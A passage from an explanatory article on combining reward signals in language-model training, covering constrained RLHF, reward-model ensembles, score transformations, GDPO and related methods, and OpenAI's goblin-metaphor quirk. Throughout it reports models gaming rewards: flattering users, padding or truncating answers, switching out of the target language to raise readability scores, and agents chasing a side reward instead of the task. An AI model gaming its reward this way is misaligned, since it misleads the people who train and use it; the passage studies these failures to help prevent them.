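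Choosing replies only by how likely users were to agree with the chatbot achieved 95% of the increase in predicted return visits achieved by the best-balanced combination of signals. But rewarding such approving reactions also led users to write shorter messages and show fewer signs of distress, which the researchers attributed to users saying less rather than feeling better. Rewarding only long messages led users to dwell on their troubles. A weighted sum of 26 signals was the only combination that increased users' appreciation and positive feeling without changing their distress. Slingshot then trained a model to imitate the replies chosen this way, and more users came back in a live A/B test.

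When the team used the same 26-signal reward for reinforcement learning with GRPO, the chatbot's replies grew from 116 words to 253 with little added content, and simulated users had fewer insights and disengaged more often. The reward's parts had stayed in balance when the team used it only to choose among replies the model already gave, but they did not stay in balance during training.

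## Combining several reward models

Other teams have had better results than Slingshot's from combining reward models during training, and in several of their experiments this reduced over-optimisation. The outcome depends on whether the signals measure the same thing and on how the developer combines them. Most of this work dates from 2023 and 2024 and used models far smaller than those behind today's chatbots, so its exact figures may not apply to those larger models.

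### Where each signal stops helping

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. They rewarded it with two scores, METEOR and an intent score. METEOR measures how closely the model's wording matches the line a person wrote, with some credit for synonyms. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as a question or a piece of information, and 0 otherwise.

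The researchers judged quality by averaging six other automatic measures rather than collecting human ratings. Three measured overlap with the person's line, and three measured variety in the model's wording. They chose these measures so that pushing either reward too far would lower the average, which they did not intend to represent human preferences. The experiment can therefore test a remedy for over-optimisation, but it gives little idea of how often it occurs.

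To find where each reward stops being useful, they trained the model on one reward at a time, with no KL penalty. In both cases, quality rose and then fell. They call a reward's score at the peak its proxy point. They then plotted quality against both scores together, fitted a smooth surface to the results of all the runs, and found its highest point. The two scores there differed from the proxy points.

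The researchers attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards. Training on intent alone also changes the METEOR score, so the intent score at which quality peaks depends on how the METEOR score has changed by then. Similarly, a cook who finds the right amount of soy sauce for a soup made with water will over-salt the soup by adding the same amount when it is made with stock.

Moskovitz and colleagues did not vary the correlation between the two scores, so their results can't show that it caused the whole shift. Quality could depend on the scores jointly even if they were uncorrelated. Either way, the limits a developer finds by testing each signal alone may be wrong when the signals are combined. OpenAI's separate tests of its April 2025 changes had a similar weakness.

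### Weights that respond to the scores

A fixed weight keeps pushing a signal's score upwards however high it already is. Moskovitz and colleagues instead set a threshold for each score, at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, and let the weights change during training to hold the scores there. Their objective is

−KL(trained model ‖ starting model) + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂ − θ₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the model's average scores on the two rewards, θ₁ and θ₂ are the thresholds, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the changing weights, called Lagrange multipliers. Training adjusts the model to make this expression as large as possible and adjusts the multipliers to make it as small as possible.

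The program samples some responses from the current model and compares their average scores with the thresholds. If the intent score is below its threshold, the program raises the multiplier on intent, so the next updates favour responses with the right intent more strongly. If the score is above the threshold, the program lowers the multiplier. With a threshold of 0.48 and an invented step size of 2, an intent score of 0.40 would raise the multiplier by 2 × 0.08, or 0.16. If the score later rose to 0.50, the multiplier would fall by 0.04.

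In the version that holds each score exactly at its threshold, the multiplier on a score can become negative, and training then penalises any further rise in that score. Once both scores are at their thresholds, the model can improve the objective only by moving back towards the starting model without lowering either score. The developer has to choose thresholds instead of weights.

The researchers compared this version with ordinary training on a fixed weighted sum. For a fair comparison, they allowed ten trial runs to choose the fixed weights, the same number they had needed to find the thresholds. Holding the scores at their thresholds gave the best quality at the end of training. Requiring each score to reach at least its threshold did almost as well, though the intent score drifted above the useful level. Maximising the weighted sum while capping each score gave worse results. The researchers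 attribute this to instability, since the objective pushes the scores up while the caps push them down.

The fixed weights also suited only the length of training the researchers had tuned them for. When they trained three times as long, quality held up better with the changing weights. Setting the thresholds 10% lower made quality rise faster at first but level off sooner, while setting them 10% higher led to over-optimisation. The jointly estimated thresholds also worked better than the ones found separately.

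Using ten runs to find thresholds would take a lot of computation for a large model, so the researchers tried adjusting the thresholds within a single run, twice as long as the others. They repeatedly measured quality and moved towards the thresholds that had given better results. This performed well and used much less computation in total. But the range of workable thresholds was small in this task, so the search may have started close to good ones.

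A similar method could keep a primary signal from losing influence. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, it would have increased the weight of the helpfulness score as soon as that score fell below a minimum threshold, and kept increasing it until the score recovered, provided the model could meet all the thresholds at once.

However, these thresholds apply to average scores. A model could meet an accuracy threshold by improving at coding while becoming more flattering about business plans. The developer also needs a quality measure that reveals the problem, and OpenAI's deployment process lacked one for sycophancy. Later work has not settled how well the method handles many signals. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used it for comparison, but with only one reward model.

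### Several estimates of the same thing

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all try to predict the same judgement. If their errors differ, a response that fools one of them may not fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared three ways of combining their scores in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. The simplest is to take the mean. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score. The third rule penalises disagreement:

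combined score = mean − λ × variance

where the variance is taken across the reward models and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and three reward models score three possible responses. The numbers are invented, and λ is 0.5.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
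| Cites an invented study | 12 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Vague | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.7 |

The mean selects the response with the invented study, because one model's mistake is large enough to outweigh the other two scores. The minimum and the disagreement penalty both select the plain, correct response. But if the other two models had made the same mistake and scored the response with the invented study 11 and 13, all three rules would have selected that response.

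Coste's team used a gold model as the standard of quality, as Gao and colleagues had done. They trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the labels to simulate disagreement among human annotators.

In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 draws per prompt, the ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. The worst-case rule and the disagreement penalty showed no over-optimisation, but averaging the ensemble's rewards led to some when the labels were noisy.

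Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced final quality, so the ensembles let the model change more before its quality suffered.

Disagreement among the reward models during training suggests why the cautious rules helped. With noisy labels, variance across the five models grew about 2.5 times when training used their mean, but only by about 20% when it used the disagreement penalty. Training on the mean apparently led to responses that some of the models overrated. Four or five reward models were enough for most of the benefit, which added to the gains from using larger reward models or more data.

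### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic about ensembles. They trained reward models on human preferences for summaries and for a chatbot's replies, and on labels showing whether one text supports another. They also tested whether it helps to vary a reward model's pretraining as well as its fine-tuning. They pretrained five models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size.

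Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on examples like those in their training data, but they often disagreed about which response was best. Given 16 summaries, two reward models with different pretraining ranked different summaries first more than half the time. Reward models that shared their pretraining agreed more often, including when they were wrong.

Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models worked best. In the best-of-N test on summaries, a larger reward model scored the summaries they selected above the starting model's 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. The rule for combining scores made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. During reinforcement learning, over-optimisation was least common with the separately pretrained ensembles,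 but it still occurred.

Taking the minimum or median of several reward models' scores requires a common baseline. Only the gaps between a model's scores matter, so one model might score every response ten points lower than another, even though both rank the responses identically. The minimum would then always come from the first model. To create a common baseline, the researchers added a small term to reward-model training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

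Some errors survived because every reward model made them. When the researchers trained a chatbot for helpfulness with an ensemble, about half its answers were lists, although only about 8% of both the preferred and rejected answers in the human data were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

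Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models can make the same mistakes on responses far from their training data. When this happens, the models agree, so penalising disagreement has no effect. Agreement among reward models is therefore reassuring only if they had a real chance of making different mistakes.

The choice of judge may explain some of the contrast with Coste's results. Coste's gold model could not reveal any bias it shared with the reward models. Eisenstein's team used two judges and found more reward hacking with the one that had not been trained on the same human preferences as the reward models.

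An ensemble would probably not have fixed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal in the GPT-4o update. Reward models trained on users' ratings would all learn the same preference for flattery, and averaging their scores would reduce the noise without removing that preference.

### Later work on merging reward models

In their 2025 experiments with repeated rounds of training, Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds. Those models had learned from different responses, so their errors could be expected to differ more than those of Coste's five copies. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores across rounds worked no better than using the newest model alone. Averaging the models' parameters to make one merged model, which takes less compute to run, also gave little advantage.

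With 160-million-parameter reward models, both the mean and the worst-case rule improved substantially. By the fourth round, they came close to the results from pooling every round's comparisons. This suggests that larger reward models benefit more from merging, but the team tested only two sizes, and the larger is still tiny.

Merging reward models does not by itself repair a language model that has already over-optimised. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by returning to the original fine-tuned model at the start of each round. When they continued from the previous round's model, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of earlier models allowed steady improvement, though not full recovery in the worst cases. A developer that builds each release on the last one may therefore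 need to return to an earlier version as well as correct the reward.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some designs in which several scoring layers share one network, and others in which each member has its own small set of extra parameters. It cites a comparison in which the extra parameters protected better against reward hacking than separate scoring layers alone. This fits Eisenstein's finding that an ensemble needs real variety among its members.

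### Signals that measure different things

Suppose the three columns of scores in the rice example came from separate models for helpfulness, accuracy and brevity. The response that cites an invented study would score 12 for helpfulness and 4 for accuracy, and both scores could be right because they measure different qualities of the response. A penalty on variance would then punish a response for being much better in one respect than in another.

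Averaging several estimates of the same quality helps to cancel their errors, but averaging scores for different qualities lets a high score for one make up for a low score for another. Taking the minimum prevents this, but it ignores every quality except the lowest-scoring one. If the plain response became more concise and its brevity score rose from 7 to 10, its minimum would still be 5, so training would not reward the improvement.

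Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed a compromise. They transform each score before adding it to the others:

u = log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here r is the response's score and r_ref is the score of a reference response that is good enough. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that annotators would prefer the response to the reference, so u is the logarithm of that probability.

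The transformation gives diminishing returns, so training gains more from improving poor responses than from improving good ones. Improving a response from 4 points below the reference to 2 points below raises u by about 1.9, while improving it from 2 points above to 4 points above raises u by only about 0.1.

For example, suppose annotators would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the untransformed scores multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by about 10. Training on the transformed scores multiplies it by only about 1.01. A reward model probably can't reliably distinguish two responses this good, so the larger factor would mostly amplify its errors.

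Adding transformed scores is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their untransformed scores add up to the same total, so training rewards them equally. After the transformation, training rewards the balanced response more, because its product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is 1.8 times the other's 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45.

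These products are the probabilities of being good on both counts only if annotators' judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response. They may not be, since an annotator who likes a response may judge both more generously. The ranking in this example holds either way, because the balanced response has at least an 80% chance of being good on both counts and the other has at most a 45% chance.

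Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the method with a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, and separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. When they trained on one reward at a time, the transformed score gave better results at every level of KL divergence, according to two judges. It also reduced how often the model formatted answers as lists or told people to consult a professional, two shortcuts that raised the untransformed scores.

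They then combined the two rewards and compared the result with the best of nine weighted sums. The transformed version produced more responses that beat the starting model's typical response on both qualities. This held even when the model had changed very little, before reward hacking became a serious problem, which suggests that some of the benefit came from balancing the two qualities. The evaluation relied on other models rather than people, and it covered only two rewards.

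For harmlessness, the researchers used stock replies such as "I can't answer that" as references in the single-reward tests. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores as the reference. Using a fixed reference for every prompt gave worse results than no transformation, because a score that is excellent for one prompt can be poor for another.

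References also determine how much each signal influences training, as weights otherwise would. If the reference for one signal is low, most responses already pass it, so training concentrates on the others. This could restore a primary signal's influence or weaken it further. The table applies both choices to the earlier example in which adding a user signal raised agreement with a false belief to 54%, again with a starting rate of 30% and β = 2. Each gap is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting.

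| References | Primary signal's gap | User signal's gap | Net gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | −1.0 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 54% |
| Easy to satisfy users, hard to satisfy the primary signal | −0.62 | +0.23 | −0.39 | 17% |
| Hard to satisfy users, easy to satisfy the primary signal | −0.19 | +1.01 | +0.82 | 69% |

In the second row, the correcting response scores 1 point above the user signal's reference and exactly at the primary signal's. Users already like this response well enough, so flattering them adds little reward. In the third row, the agreeing response scores exactly at the user signal's reference and 1 point above the primary signal's. Even the false answer counts as good enough on the primary signal, so the penalty for it nearly disappears. With the same method, the references in the second row cut agreement from 54% to 17%, and those in the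 third raise it to 69%.

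## When the easier reward wins

Two rewards can have the same weight and still differ greatly in influence, because one is easier to earn. Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA found this in *GDPO* (2026), when they trained language models on competition mathematics with two yes-or-no rewards. The correctness reward was 1 if the final answer was right. The length reward was 1 if the response stayed within 4,000 tokens. The models write out long working before they answer, and shorter working costs less to run.

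Writing less is easier for a model than solving harder problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 training steps, and its correctness score dipped over the same period. Correctness then recovered, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 of the 500 steps.

GRPO training cut DeepSeek-R1-7B's share of over-long answers on AIME, a hard competition for American school students, from 85.6% to 2.1%, but the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%. On four other benchmarks, where the original model had gone over the limit less often, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points.

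The length reward measures exactly what the researchers wanted, so the model did not exploit a flaw in it. Some AIME problems may need more than 4,000 tokens of working, in which case the limit imposes a real trade-off, like the call centre that gave callers more time and got longer queues. The length reward could also have lowered accuracy by more than 5 points, because that figure compares the trained model with the same model before training, which scored 55.4%. A model trained on correctness alone might well have scored higher than that, but the results don't include one.

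### Turning down the weight

Giving length a smaller weight, the obvious remedy, had little effect. Liu's team kept the weight on correctness at 1 and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model with length weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of over-long AIME answers under GRPO hardly moved, at 2.5% and 2.3%. It rose clearly only at 0.25, to 4.9%, still far below the original 85.6%.

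Liu and colleagues conclude that a model tends to maximise the easier reward unless the gap in weights is large enough to make up for the gap in difficulty. GRPO's arithmetic suggests a further reason. GRPO adds up each response's rewards and then calculates

advantage = (total − group's average total) / standard deviation of the group's totals

A response's advantage sets how strongly the update raises or lowers its probability. In the earlier business-plan example, the four responses scored 2, 4, 4 and 6, so the standard deviation is 1.63 and the advantages are −1.22, 0, 0 and 1.22.

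When a problem is so hard that every response gets it wrong, the totals differ only because of the length reward. With a length weight of 1, each total is either 0 or 1, and with a weight of 0.25, each is either 0 or 0.25. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the totals, so the advantages are identical. The same is true of problems so easy that every response gets them right, so lowering the weight has an effect only when some responses are right and others wrong.

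### Normalising each reward separately

Liu's team object to the division for another reason. Suppose the model writes two responses, and the first earns neither reward. If the second earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second earns both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages don't change. The researchers argue that a response should be reinforced more strongly for earning both rewards than for earning one.

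Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), applies the formula to each reward separately, then adds the weighted results. At this stage, totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of ±0.71, while 0 and 2 now give ±1.41. A final rescaling across the whole training batch stops the advantages growing with the number of rewards.

When three responses each earn exactly one of the two rewards, GDPO with equal weights gives all three an advantage of zero, as GRPO does, because each response's two normalised scores cancel. This contradicts another of the paper's claims, that GDPO can separate these responses.

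In the two-response example, both methods favour the same response and differ only in how strongly. In larger groups they can favour different responses, and GDPO's choice isn't always the better one. The next table shows an invented group of four responses. Its last column uses a different length reward, which counts only when the answer is correct.

| Response | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO with conditional length reward |
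|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, too long | +0.50 | +0.37 | +0.87 |
| B: correct, too long | +0.50 | +0.37 | +0.87 |
| C: wrong, too long | −1.50 | −1.37 | −0.87 |
| D: wrong, within the limit | +0.50 | +0.63 | −0.87 |

GRPO gives the short wrong answer the same advantage as each of the two correct ones. GDPO gives it a larger advantage than the correct ones, because only one response met the length limit and normalising each reward separately gives rarer successes larger advantages.

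GDPO also maximised length first and lost some correctness early on, but the smaller model then recovered more of it than under GRPO and kept improving until training ended. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.1% on AIME with GDPO, compared with 50.2% with GRPO, and only 0.2% of its answers were too long. Averaged over all five benchmarks, the gain in accuracy was just half a point. GDPO's advantage is better established on a separate task, calling software tools. The researchers repeated each run five times, and GDPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%.

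Lowering the length weight also had little effect under GDPO, where the weight can't cancel within a group because GDPO applies it after dividing. Cancellation is therefore only part of the explanation. As long as some responses are too long, the length reward still favours those within the limit, and over 500 steps even a small weight can bring nearly all responses under it.

### Counting length only when the answer is right

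Making the length reward conditional on correctness, as in the table, worked better than reducing its weight. A short wrong answer earns nothing, a long correct one earns 1, and a short correct one earns 2, so the model can no longer earn the length reward without answering correctly.

With this reward and GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.7% on AIME, up from 55.4% before training, and 12.3% of its answers were too long. So at least some of the earlier loss was avoidable. The weights also began to have the expected effect, as these GRPO results on AIME show.

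| Length weight | Accuracy, plain reward | Too long, plain reward | Accuracy, conditional reward | Too long, conditional reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 55.5% | 38.3% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 56.5% | 43.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 56.8% | 51.2% |

AIME has only 30 problems, and the researchers sampled 16 answers to each, so differences of about a point may be noise. The change in length is much too large to be noise. The trade-off also remains, since the more accurate models in the right-hand columns broke the limit more often.

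*BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple, 2026) used a condition of this kind when training models to describe images. Captions were rewarded for accuracy, coverage and good prose. A longer caption can cover more of the image, while a shorter one contains fewer claims that could be wrong, so a model could exploit length in either direction. The prose score therefore counted only if the caption's length was reasonably close to that of a reference caption. The researchers also tested another team's model, whose captions were meant mainly to help answer questions about the image. Its question-answering score was 12.6 points higher than its starting model's, but its captions were three times as long and did worse in head-to-head comparisons.

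*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's log of training runs, recommends making extra rewards conditional on correctness over normalising each reward separately. None of its four variants of GDPO beat a baseline with conditional rewards. The log attributes the first failure to five separately normalised rewards diluting the one for correctness. The evidence is thin, since one of the four runs ran out of memory, but dilution is a plausible risk. If a developer normalises five rewards separately and weights them equally, correctness gets only a fifth of the total weight.

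Placing a condition on a reward works only if the developer can test for what the condition is meant to protect, which is much easier for mathematics than for comments on a business plan. Meta suggested optimising for hearts only while the helpfulness score stays high, but that score is itself learned, so a chatbot that found a way to inflate it would also qualify for the hearts reward.

### Adding a third reward

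Liu's team also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write programs, first with a reward for passing tests and a conditional length reward, then with a third reward for code that runs without errors. This directly tests how an additional reward affects the existing ones.

The new reward reduced errors. On CodeContests, one of four test sets, the share of programs with errors fell from 14.1% to 3.9% under GRPO and from 13.2% to 2.5% under GDPO. Under GRPO, the share of tests passed rose on three of the four sets, but so did the share of over-long responses, which went from 14.2% to 19.3% on CodeContests. Under GDPO, the model kept to the length limit better, but the share of tests passed fell on all four sets, by between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. Still, although a reward for error-free code hardly conflicts with passing tests,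 adding it appears to have led to more over-long responses under GRPO and fewer passed tests under GDPO.

### When one score varies more than the other

A difference in spread can also give two equally weighted rewards unequal influence.

Suppose a developer adds an accuracy score to an approval score, each with a weight of 1, and the two are independent. Across the responses to a prompt, accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and approval has one of 0.5. Variances of independent scores add, so the total has a variance of 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26 and a standard deviation of about 0.51. The total's correlation with each score is that score's standard deviation divided by the total's:

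accuracy: 0.1 / 0.51 ≈ 0.20

approval: 0.5 / 0.51 ≈ 0.98

Ranking responses by the total is almost the same as ranking them by approval. GRPO doesn't correct this, because it divides every total in the group by the same number. Multiplying the accuracy score by five would equalise the two scores' spreads, but the spreads tend to change during training.

Yes-or-no rewards can easily produce these spreads. If half of all responses earn a reward, its standard deviation is 0.5. If 99% earn it, the standard deviation is about 0.1. A safety check that nearly every response passes will therefore have a low correlation with the total. This means only that the check seldom affects which response scores higher, and a response that fails it still loses a full point.

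The general formula comes from *MO-GRPO*, which also allows for correlated rewards. *MO-GRPO* tested the effect by training small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese or Chinese. One reward measured accuracy against a reference translation, and the other measured readability. In the Japanese runs, readability scores varied more than accuracy scores, and GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy. One 3-billion-parameter model avoided difficult Japanese words until it stopped using Japanese and just simplified the English. On the Chinese task, the share of its outputs that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%.

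The remedy is to normalise each reward separately. GDPO, published four months later, does much the same but adds weights and batch rescaling. With the earlier method, only 5.6% of the outputs weren't in Chinese. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, preferred its translations to the starting model's 72% of the time, compared with 33% for GRPO's.

The problem came partly from unequal spread and partly from the readability score, which gave high marks to text in the wrong language. Adding a large penalty for non-Chinese output reduced GRPO's share of such output to 1.2%, and the judge preferred its translations to the starting model's 71.5% of the time, almost as often as with separate normalisation. On the Japanese task, normalising each reward with a fixed average and spread throughout training, measured once on older data, also prevented the hacking. The scale of the rewards therefore seems to matter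 more than recalculating it for every group.

Giving rewards equal influence can itself be a mistake, because safety may matter more than style, and some reward models are less reliable than others. A score may also vary little because the responses hardly differ in the quality it measures, in which case the remaining variation is mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this noise. If the noise stays constant while the standard deviation halves, the minimum error in GRPO's update quadruples.

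### Two rewards that restrain each other

A better balance between rewards can delay a collapse without preventing it. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics without an answer key. One reward measured agreement, the share of the model's sampled answers that matched the response's answer. The other measured how confident the model was in each token it wrote. Adding the two before normalising gave the confidence reward roughly ten times as much effect on the update as the agreement reward. Normalising them separately raised the model's best score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 69.4% to 73.0%.

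Each reward failed when used alone. Trained only on confidence, a 1.5-billion-parameter model shrank its responses to templates of about 100 tokens, and its accuracy had fallen to zero by step 200. Trained only on agreement, it converged on a dominant answer, and accuracy fell from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140. With both rewards, accuracy stayed above 65% until step 200, then fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. The researchers prevented this collapse, at least until training ended at step 340, by penalising changes to the 2% of tokens most responsible for making the model's output less varied.

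The second reward protected the model for a while because the short templates that earned the confidence reward did not improve agreement. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on both rewards without the extra penalty still scored 80% on GSM8K at step 340. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact timing of a collapse means little.

### A tiny reward at full strength

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much damage a small reward can do when its weight cancels. The study trained agents, models that act step by step, on household tasks in a text-based world. Completing a task earned 10 points and failing earned none. An extra reward, which encouraged the agent to predict what it would observe next, could change the total for an attempt by at most 0.1.

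Although the addition was small next to 10 points, all eleven runs that kept it under GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. On the household tasks, the agents ended up predicting their observations almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. Cutting the weight from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 made no difference, and success rates were 1% or less in every case.

The cause is the same cancellation as with length. Early in training, all the attempts in a group often fail, so they differ only in the small extra reward. After division by the standard deviation, scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 give advantages of −1, 0 and 1, and so do scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. The extra reward then affects training as strongly as success would. When Wang removed the division and changed nothing else, the agents did about as well as those trained without the extra reward.

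Liu's team tried the same change and got the opposite result. In their tool-calling task, none of the responses from a model trained without the division were correctly formatted, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO.

These two findings may have the same explanation, though nobody has tested it. In the tool-calling task, format was worth at most 1 point, while the correctness score could vary by 6. When all the responses to a prompt tied on correctness, the division would have scaled small differences in format up to full strength. It amplifies any minor reward in this way, whether that reward helps the model learn something it needs, as in one study, or distracts it, as in the other.

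### Disagreement about the division

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division because it adjusts the size of each training step to the prompt, with larger steps where rewards vary little. Wang replies that when a minor reward supplies most of the variation, these larger steps go in the wrong direction.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) takes a third position, that updates should be smaller when rewards rise and fall together and larger when they conflict. GRPO's denominator already has this effect, because positively correlated rewards give the total a wider spread. But the reward with the largest scale dominates that spread. In the paper's example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the total's variance, so a strong correlation between the other two hardly changes the denominator. CorrGRPO keeps the weighted total but divides it by a number calculated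 from the rewards' correlations, which don't depend on scale.

All the responses in a group share that denominator, so changing it alters how much a prompt counts in the update but never which response scores higher. In the accuracy and approval example, the advantage would still correlate at 0.98 with approval. *MO-GRPO* treats that imbalance as the fault to correct, whereas Hu and colleagues leave the total unchanged so that it reflects the weights the developer chose.

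| Method | Divides by | Does a wider spread give a reward more influence? | Does a small weight stay small when responses tie on the main reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Spread of the total | Yes | No |
| GRPO without division | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| GDPO | Each reward's own spread | No | Yes |
| CorrGRPO | A measure of correlation | Yes | Yes |

The last column follows from the formulas, and only the first two rows have been through Wang's experiment.

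In coding tests with seven rewards, CorrGRPO beat both GRPO and GDPO on average at all four model sizes. With 7 billion parameters, models trained with CorrGRPO solved an average of 51.5% of problems, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. With 1.5 billion, CorrGRPO led by only about 1 percentage point. Each team's own method won its own comparison, as usually happens, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters. The choice of method probably depends on the rewards. Separate normalisation suits a useful reward on a small scale, but not a reward that the developer wants to keep minor.

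### Rewards that run out

Once every response in a group earns a yes-or-no reward, that reward no longer affects the update. This probably helped the maths models recover. After the first 100 steps, nearly all their responses met the length limit, so most remaining differences in score came from correctness.

A learned approval score may never stop providing a training signal, because it gives slightly different numbers to almost any two responses. In the gold-model experiments, such scores kept rising long after quality had peaked. If all the responses to a prompt are equally accurate, GRPO will rescale the remaining differences in approval, however small, into a full-strength training signal.

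Wang compared a confidence reward, which soon reached its ceiling for every response, with a prediction reward, whose scores kept varying. Only the prediction reward caused a collapse. Continued variation alone wasn't enough to cause one; in every collapse, the model could also raise the score without doing the task, as a chatbot can raise its approval score by flattering people.

A primary signal that is a yes-or-no check has the opposite weakness. Suppose it gives 1 to any response that doesn't endorse a false belief, and the model fails once in 1,000 responses. With groups of 16, at least one response fails on only about 1.6% of prompts. On the rest, the check scores every response the same, and approval can favour milder flattery that the check allows, such as calling an ordinary business plan inspired. The developer could limit approval's effect too, by giving no credit above a set level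 or, as in constrained training, by lowering its weight once the average score is high enough.

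## The goblin metaphors in GPT-5 models

An additional reward can also change a model's behaviour in settings where the developer never applied it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several of the GPT-5 models, which succeeded GPT-4o in ChatGPT, kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Users reported phrases such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting that made answers playful and enthusiastic about science.

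### How OpenAI noticed

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't say how common either word was before the launch, and the rise did not worry the company much at the time.

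Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. This time OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

That concentration doesn't show that training was responsible. The system prompt for the Nerdy personality included an instruction to use language playfully, which OpenAI says partly explains the quirk, and people who chose the personality may also have talked more about fantasy games. OpenAI had to look at the rewards to find out whether training had contributed.

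### Comparing outputs for the same task

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. Keeping the task the same matters because answers to a question about Tolkien are more likely to mention goblins than answers to a question about tax, and may score differently for reasons unrelated to those words.

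The Nerdy reward stood out, scoring responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, the size of the score gap or the results for other rewards. Sixteen datasets out of 21 would give the same percentage. With 21 datasets, a reward unrelated to goblins would reach at least that percentage by chance about 1.3% of the time, and a search through 50 such rewards would find at least one that did about half the time. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because the usage figures had already pointed to the Nerdy personality.

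The rule that Shapira and colleagues derived for agreement, applied to creature words, implies that light training makes these words more common if responses containing them score higher on average. This is true even if the reward favours playful writing in general and goblins are just more common in such writing.

The distinction matters for repairing the reward. A developer could correct a reward model that overrates one word, but any reward for playfulness might keep favouring goblins if playful responses tend to contain them. OpenAI could tell which is the case by replacing "little goblin" with "little nuisance" in otherwise unchanged responses and scoring them again. It reports no such test and does not say where the Nerdy scores came from, though Mother Jones attributes them to human evaluators.

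### How the habit left its setting

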